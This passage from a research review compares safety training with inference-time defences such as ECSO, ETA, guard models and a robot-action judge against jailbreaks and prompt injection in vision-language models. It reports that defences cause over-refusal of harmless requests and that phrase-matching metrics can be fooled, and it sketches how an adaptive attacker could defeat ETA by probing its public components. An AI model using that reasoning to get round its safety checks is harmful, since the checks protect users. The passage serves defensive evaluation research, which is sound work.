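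Chakraborty and colleagues' success on Jailbreak in Pieces is also hard to explain by a leak if much of the harm is in the picture. Their method suppresses harmful answers directly, which may help it work across different kinds of input. They report that it preserved the model's usefulness, but Hu and colleagues found otherwise when they tested textual unlearning on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model repeated itself and scored zero on two of four general benchmarks, including MM-Vet. One possible cause is that the first term of the loss has no lower limit. Each tenfold reduction in the probability of a harmful answer lowers the loss by the same amount, so training can keep pushing the model away from harmful text even after damaging its ability to write. Plain refusal training on text avoided this collapse, and the model's MM-Vet score went from 29.8 to 30.6.

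VLSBench is difficult even for models trained on images. The best result for LLaVA-1.5-7B after training was 35.5%, from reinforcement learning on SPA-VL. A prompt telling the model to consider safety raised the rate to 44.5% on a sample of 500 pairs, so the model could recognise more of the risks than its training had taught it to act on. Qwen2-VL scored high after multimodal training, but its MM-Vet score fell from 53.8 to 30.3. VLSBench contains only unsafe pairs, so it can't measure whether a model has become too cautious.

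### Evidence from newer models

Most of these experiments used LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023. Chen and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters and acknowledge that bigger models may behave differently. More recent studies mostly test finished models without varying their safety data, so they can show whether newer models have similar weaknesses but can't trace those weaknesses to particular training examples.

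*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested whether eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Qwen3-VL, were safe for the right reason. The benchmark has 1,181 combinations of picture and request, each labelled with the expected response and the evidence that justifies it. The models answered each request normally and then, in a separate test, identified the evidence and the source of the risk. They also answered altered versions, in which the researchers had usually removed or replaced whatever made the original dangerous.

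Across all models, 29.8% of responses were suitably safe but explained the risk incompletely, and only 9.8% were suitably safe and explained it correctly. The models scored about 71% each for identifying the relevant text and the relevant part of the picture, but only 44% for explaining how the two combined to create a risk. This fits the results from VLSBench, where the risk often lies in the combination of text and picture.

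A model's explanation may not reflect what caused its answer, as Li and Liu acknowledge, so the altered versions provide better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 77.9% of the dangerous originals in this part of the test. When the researchers removed the danger from those cases, it stopped responding cautiously in 74.9% of them. In the remaining quarter, something other than the danger was therefore enough to keep its responses cautious. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision, a model from ByteDance, stopped responding cautiously 96.4% of the time but had recognised only 37.0% of the dangerous originals.

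Larger models were not consistently safer. Qwen3-VL complied with 32.0% of unsafe requests at 4 billion parameters, 34.0% at 8 billion and 38.7% at 235 billion. Claude had the lowest rate, at 20.7%, but GPT-5.4, which judged the answers, classified 29.6% of Claude's responses as over-refusal. GPT-5.4 also wrote most of the reference annotations, though human reviewers agreed with 92.5% of the judgments they checked.

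Refusals in newer models can also depend on features unrelated to danger, such as the blank white picture that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse harmless requests far more often. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told Qwen3-VL-8B and two older models to answer only when they were certain. The models then declined many ordinary questions about pictures that they had answered without the instruction, although their internal calculations still responded to the picture. This effect came from a prompt, so it is weak evidence about what safety training teaches, but it shows that a model can decline to answer without losing the visual information it needs.

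The exact figures in *Safety Mirage* are unlikely to apply to a commercial model in 2026. They depend on a dataset of about 3,000 pairs, all written by one model from one prompt. A large developer trains on far more varied data, in which no single opening would predict the answer so well. But the problem comes from the data and could affect a model of any size. Many automated pipelines still use one or two models to write all their requests, and such a pipeline can easily produce thousands of examples with the same habits of phrasing.

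Recent training protects against some unfamiliar attacks. The protection from training on Shayegani and colleagues' small dataset carried over to robot-safety requests, and GPT-5.6 and the models trained with ReSI resisted many held-out attacks. But the GPT-5.6 and ReSI results mainly concern prompt injection and text jailbreaks, and neither study tested whether a small change of wording would bring the old failures back.

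## Whether inference-time defences escape the same limits

Red-team training can leave a model open to attacks that look different from its training examples, even when they ask for the same harm. Gou et al. and Ding et al. propose protecting the model at inference time instead. This is an improvement only if it handles unfamiliar attacks better without costing more or blocking more harmless requests.

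Defences such as ECSO and ETA detect a harmful answer and then replace it, so they can fail at either stage:

harmful answers delivered = u · (1 − d + d·f)

- u is the share of attacks that get a harmful answer from the unprotected model.
- d is the share of those answers that the defence detects.
- f is the share of detected answers whose replacement is also harmful.

Suppose u is 60% and the defence detects 95% of harmful answers. If 10% of the replacements are harmful, 8.7% of attacks still succeed. If 90% are harmful, 54.3% succeed at the same detection rate. Because u, the detection rate and the share of harmful replacements all vary between attack classes, a defence's overall success rate depends on which attacks people use, just as a trained model's does.

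### ECSO's self-check and captions

ECSO has the model judge its own answer and, if the answer is harmful, write a new one from a caption instead of the picture. An experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that the rewriting can be weaker than the self-check, even though the self-check relies on the same model that wrote the harmful answer. ECSO barely helped LLaVA-1.5-7B against optimised pictures with harmful text, which still succeeded 95.0% of the time. When the researchers kept ECSO's self-check but used ETA's method to write the new answer, the rate fell to 25.0%. The self-check must therefore have caught at least about three quarters of the harmful answers, and ECSO then replaced most of them with other harmful answers.

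ECSO also does little against attacks in the user's text, which it keeps. On a set of harmful text requests with a sentence added to make the model comply, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 98.9% of the time without ECSO and 90.2% with it. ETA reduced the rate to 2.3% using only its check on the answer, since the requests had no images.

The caption is another possible point of failure. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested how much captions help a language model that can't see the picture. Several models received the requests from MM-SafetyBench, first alone and then with captions written by Qwen2-VL-7B. With captions, the attack success rate on pictures of harmful keywords fell from 77.7% to 38.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but only from 87.6% to 86.7% for the 70-billion-parameter version. On VLGuard's unsafe pictures, captions raised the rate for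 Mistral-7B from 43.9% to 66.3%. These rates come from phrase matching, which missed some refusals in unusual wording, so the exact values are unreliable. They still suggest that captioning a picture doesn't guarantee a refusal.

Captions can also introduce harm. Guo and colleagues give examples in which Qwen2-VL produced hateful or historically false statements when asked neutrally to describe a picture. They don't report how often this happens.

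### ETA's categories, thresholds and reward model

ETA's picture check compares each picture with a single sentence that lists seven descriptions: unsafe, porn, violent, political, physically harmful, illegal and private. The list doesn't name hate, fraud or self-harm, although "unsafe" or "illegal" might cover some cases, and it includes "political", which applies to many harmless news photographs. Somebody had to choose what to list, as they would when writing the harm policy for a training dataset. Changing the sentence is much quicker than retraining a model, but a developer still has to notice that something is missing.

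Ding and colleagues used MM-SafetyBench to set both of ETA's thresholds and then tested ETA on the same benchmark, so that result is weaker evidence about new attacks. ETA also worked on SPA-VL and FigStep, which were not used to set the thresholds.

ETA's reward model scores the answer without the picture or the user's question, which ETA replaces with a general instruction to respond safely. Replacing the question helps because a reward model given only an innocent question might score a harmful answer above a refusal. But without the picture or the question, the reward model cannot recognise an answer that is dangerous only in context. For example, instructions for frying mushrooms look harmless unless the reader knows that the picture shows wild ones. ETA is therefore likely to have difficulty with the implicit risks that Deng and colleagues studied.

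Ding and colleagues also measured the trade-off between catching harmful answers and leaving harmless ones alone. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B as percentages. TextVQA tests how well a model reads text in ordinary pictures.

| When ETA rewrites the answer | Unsafe answers on SPA-VL | TextVQA accuracy | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 46.0 | 58.2 | – |
| When the picture check flags a problem | 12.5 | 55.5 | 4.4 |
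| When the answer check flags a problem | 13.2 | 57.6 | 1.8 |
| When either check flags a problem | 11.7 | 55.1 | 6.0 |
| When both checks flag a problem | 17.0 | 58.2 | 0.3 |

Even the strictest rule left 11.7% of the answers unsafe, so adjusting the rule can't remove all the failures. Some harmful answers must have passed both checks or remained harmful after rewriting. A developer can choose how strict to make the rule without retraining, which is an advantage over safety training, but better protection still means more interference with harmless requests.

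### Red-teaming for guard models

A guard model is a separate model that classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Developers can use one guard for many models, but the guard has to learn from examples too. StepSafe, the monitor for AI agents that Gu and colleagues built, improved when they added red-team data to its training set. Pi and colleagues proposed an unsafe-content detector as an alternative to safety training, but it also needed training on a large dataset.

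*LLaVAShield* (2026), which aims to safeguard multi-turn conversations that include pictures, shows how much work can go into a red-team dataset. Its taxonomy has eight areas of harm and 60 subcategories, each with a definition and an example written by the researchers. A language model generated further harmful goals, and people removed poor or repetitive ones, leaving 348. GPT-4o extracted 1,404 keywords from these, and an automated search found a picture for each.

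For the red-teaming, one model then attacked a target model, and a third scored the target's answers. The system tried different continuations of each conversation and spent more effort on the promising ones. The researchers kept 756 unsafe conversations, which three annotators verified using a procedure for reaching agreement. Three experts also reviewed all 52 computer-generated pictures.

Building datasets for safety training involved most of the same tasks, including writing a taxonomy, finding pictures and checking labels. If each of the three annotators spent ten minutes on every conversation, verification alone would take 378 hours and cost about $11,000 at the earlier example's rate of $30 an hour. Guards therefore don't remove the need for red-teaming, although sharing one guard among many models spreads the cost.

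A developer can avoid some of this work by using an existing language model as the guard. Guo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 check the text of each request before a vision-language model answered it. When given neither the picture nor a caption, the 8-billion-parameter version let through 0.7% of the requests in VLSafe, where the harm is in the text. But it let through 79.6% of VLGuard's unsafe requests about safe pictures. Many of those requests make sense only with the picture.

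When the guard's prompt named the kind of harm to look for, the share of FigStep attacks it let through fell from 26.2% to 7.6% for the smaller Llama and from 35.2% to 2.8% for the larger one. But those prompts came from the benchmark's own harm categories, and someone deploying a guard wouldn't know the category of a request in advance.

### How tests can flatter a defence

Guo and colleagues asked why simple attacks succeed against most vision-language models while simple defences stop almost all of the same attacks. One explanation they offer is that the defences also make models refuse many harmless requests. They tested models trained on VLGuard and models protected by AdaShield's safety prompt. Both kinds often refused to describe safe pictures or answer questions from which the harmful content had been removed. Some of these questions no longer made sense without their original pictures,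 so not every refusal was a mistake. Still, the AdaShield results show that a defence can cause over-refusal even when it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

They then showed that a high safety score can mean little by building a sham defence that told models to say "I'm sorry" after answering each question. Phrase matching counted the apologies as refusals, so the measured attack success rate on FigStep fell almost to zero for all three models tested. On MM-Vet, which contains only harmless questions, the measured refusal rate rose from zero to nearly 100%, yet InternVL2, one of the three, lost only a little accuracy because it was still answering the questions.

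A real defence can benefit from the same flaw by accident. ETA's rewritten answers begin with "As an AI assistant", and the list of refusal phrases that Ding and colleagues used for their secondary measure includes "as an ai". If the matching ignores capital letters, every rewritten answer would count as a refusal, whatever followed. Ding and colleagues' main results avoid this problem because they come from a judge model that evaluates the whole answer.

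Guo and colleagues compared phrase matching with Llama Guard and found that the two methods agreed about as often as chance would predict, with Cohen's kappa mostly close to zero or negative. Kappa can be low even when two methods usually give the same verdict, if nearly all answers fall into one category. A very large effect can also appear under both methods, as it did when VLGuard training stopped FigStep. But small differences between two defences mean little unless a reliable judge has read the answers.

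### Adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attackers could defeat many published defences. This weakens the claim that inference-time protection handles unanticipated attacks, because the main tests of ECSO and ETA used attacks fixed in advance. ETA's hardest test combined an image that other researchers had already optimised with a standard added sentence. The low attack success rates against ETA show that it resists attacks designed without it in mind.

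An attacker who knew about ETA could test inputs on copies of CLIP and the reward model, since both are publicly available. ETA intervenes only when both checks flag a problem, so an attack has to get past just one. Keeping ETA secret might slow the attacker down, but the model's replies can reveal that a defence has intervened.

Comparisons of training and inference-time defences should use the same kind of attacker for both. SafeMLLM resisted attacks that Yin and colleagues optimised against the finished model. Until someone tests ETA or ECSO in the same way, their results on fixed attacks can't show that either does better than this kind of training.

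### Both approaches on robots

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested refusal training and an inference-time check on vision-language-action models, which take pictures and an instruction and produce a robot's movements. Their benchmark pairs safe and unsafe tasks that need almost the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray and putting it on a cooktop. If a robot can do the safe task but not the unsafe one, poor motor skill is unlikely to be the only reason it fails.

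The researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks. The models became better at these tasks and at the unsafe versions, which they had not been trained on. The researchers then repeated the training with an equal number of refusal examples. In each refusal, the robot started the task, approached the relevant area, and returned to a safe position. Software generated these movements automatically, so nobody had to guide a robot through dangerous tasks.

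The table shows average simulation results in per cent. The last column counts the attempts in which the robot reached the point where harm was imminent, even if it then dropped the object or missed.

| Model and training | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks nearly or fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, safe examples only | 36 | 33 | 61 |
| π0, with refusals | 36 | 4 | 6 |
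| VLA-Adapter, safe examples only | 25 | 22 | 44 |
| VLA-Adapter, with refusals | 26 | 1 | 3 |

The last column matters because a robot that tries a hazardous task and fails can look safe. Refusal training cut near-completions as sharply as completions, so the robots had stopped attempting most of the hazardous tasks. They completed safe tasks as often as before, which shows they hadn't just become less capable.

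The result also held on a real robot arm. With π0, refusal training reduced unsafe task completion from 39.6% to 0.4%, while safe task completion went from 46.0% to 47.4%. The experiment used 100 trials per instruction and harmless substitutes, such as a soft mannequin for a baby.

The remaining failures in simulation were mostly in tasks where the safe and unsafe versions looked and sounded alike, such as handing an object to a baby. Failures largely disappeared for hazards that were easy to distinguish from safe tasks, such as inserting something into an electrical outlet. Chen and colleagues conclude that refusal training can teach surface patterns, the same weakness *Safety Mirage* found in VLGuard. The same method generated the refusal examples and the tests, so these results don't show how well the robots would refuse new kinds of hazard. The real arm completed none of its 100 unsafe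 hand-overs to the mannequin, so the simulated weakness may also depend on the set-up.

For the inference-time check, the researchers left the robot's model unchanged and used a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a judge of whether the next step could cause harm. If the judge flagged the step, the robot would hold still. The table shows how well the judge classified tasks, in per cent.

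| Hazard | Unsafe tasks caught | Safe tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100 | 5 |
| Fire | 100 | 33 |
| Privacy | 100 | 0 |
| Personal injury | 93 | 22 |
| Food | 75 | 0 |
| Chemical | 73 | 13 |
| Property | 0 | 0 |

The judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards. When the robot was about to throw away valuables, for example, the judge gave the action a risk score of 0.1 out of 1 and allowed it. Its prompt mentioned only "harm", and the judge evidently didn't count losing a valuable object as harm. Rewriting the prompt might fix this, but developers would have to know about the gap first. The full benchmark has only five property scenarios, so the zero detection rate comes from a small sample.

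The judge also relied heavily on the words of the instruction. It caught 24.2% of unsafe tasks from the picture alone and 91.6% from the text alone, but with text alone it also wrongly flagged 25.0% of safe tasks. Using both cut false alarms to 13.8% but lowered the share of unsafe tasks caught to 83.3%. An instruction that makes a dangerous task sound innocent could therefore mislead the judge, much as rewording misled the models trained on VLGuard.

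False alarms would be a serious problem for a household robot. If one task in 1,000 were hazardous, a judge with these error rates would stop about 138 safe tasks in every 1,000 and still miss one hazard in six.

These results don't show that training works better than the judge, because the training results measure what the robots did, while the judge results measure how accurately a model classified tasks. Chen and colleagues don't report how often a robot with the judge completed unsafe tasks, or how either approach holds up against someone trying to defeat it.

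### Time per answer and break-even cost

An inference-time defence adds computation every time someone uses the model, whereas developers run safety training once per dataset. Ding and colleagues measured the average number of seconds per answer on two benchmarks of ordinary questions.

| Model and benchmark | Unprotected | With ECSO | With ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMBench | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
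| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ScienceQA | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B, MMBench | 0.52 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B, ScienceQA | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

An unprotected answer took 0.33 seconds on average. ETA added 0.10 seconds and ECSO added 0.40, more than doubling the time. Ding and colleagues attribute ECSO's delay to unnecessary rewriting after mistaken self-checks, but Gou and colleagues found that LLaVA wrongly flagged only 1.2% of its answers on MMBench. If that rate also applied here, each false alarm would have to add about 20 seconds to account for the delay. The self-check itself is a more likely cause, because it runs the model a second time on every request.

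These figures are for harmless questions with short answers, so they don't include the full overhead during an attack, when ETA generates five versions of every sentence. ETA also keeps an 8-billion-parameter reward model in memory, which more than doubles the parameters needed to run a 7-billion-parameter model. A larger judge can be slower still. The one in *HazardArena* took about three seconds per check, so the system ran it at the start and then about every 20 steps, using its last verdict in between. This keeps the robot moving, but a hazard that appears between checks may go unnoticed until the next one.

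A simple calculation compares the one-off cost with the running cost. If a training dataset costs C and a defence adds c to the cost of each query, the two cost the same after

n = C / c queries

In the earlier cost example, a dataset of 3,000 handmade pairs cost $90,000. If an inference-time defence adds $0.0005 per query, it costs as much as the dataset after 180 million queries. A service with a million queries a day would reach that number in about six months, while one with 10,000 a day would take 49 years. At low volumes, inference-time defence is therefore cheaper than training on handmade data.

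If models do almost all the work and the dataset costs $2,500, the break-even point falls to 5 million queries, which the smaller service would reach in about 16 months. If attacks become harder to find and the next dataset costs $330,000, the break-even point rises to 660 million queries. A developer who has to replace the dataset every year pays for it again each time.

The extra $0.0005 is an invented figure and may be too high for a fast defence. If a processor costs $2 an hour and handles one request at a time, ETA's 0.10 seconds costs about $0.00006 and ECSO's 0.40 seconds about $0.0002. Break-even would then take about 1.6 billion queries for ETA and 405 million for ECSO. These calculations leave out the cost of engineering and of building a guard or reward model when no suitable one exists. They also assume that training and the defence protect equally well, which is rarely true for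 any particular attack.

### Combining training with inference-time checks

Developers can combine approaches. Products built on GPT-5.6, for example, have safeguards beyond the model's own training. A multimodal system can check the picture and text before the model answers, rely on the model's training while it answers, and check the result before showing it to the user.

Ding and colleagues provide some evidence that safety training and inference-time defences complement each other. They added ETA to the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, which had already received multimodal safety training. The table gives unsafe rates in per cent.

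| Test | Llama 3.2 alone | Llama 3.2 with ETA |
|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 19.2 | 4.0 |
| FigStep | 41.6 | 8.2 |
| FigStep with an added sentence | 44.0 | 3.2 |
| Optimised picture with harmful text | 15.0 | 7.5 |

The rate fell by half or more on every test, so ETA caught many attacks that Llama's training had missed.

Layered defences help most when they fail on different attacks. In *HazardArena*, the judge allowed the robot to throw away valuables, while refusal training reduced completion of that task on the real arm from 41% to zero. In simulation, refusal training did poorly at stopping the robot from handing objects to a baby, but the judge caught 93% of personal hazards. A robot with both defences might therefore avoid hazards that one alone would miss, although Chen and colleagues didn't test the combination.

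Each layer can also block harmless requests. If any layer can block an answer, the system follows the "either" rule from ETA's experiments, which wrongly flagged 6.0% of harmless cases, compared with 0.3% when both checks had to agree. A developer can reduce these errors by raising each check's threshold for intervening, or by sending doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate judge. Choosing those thresholds requires both harmless examples and attacks, and both must resemble what users will send.
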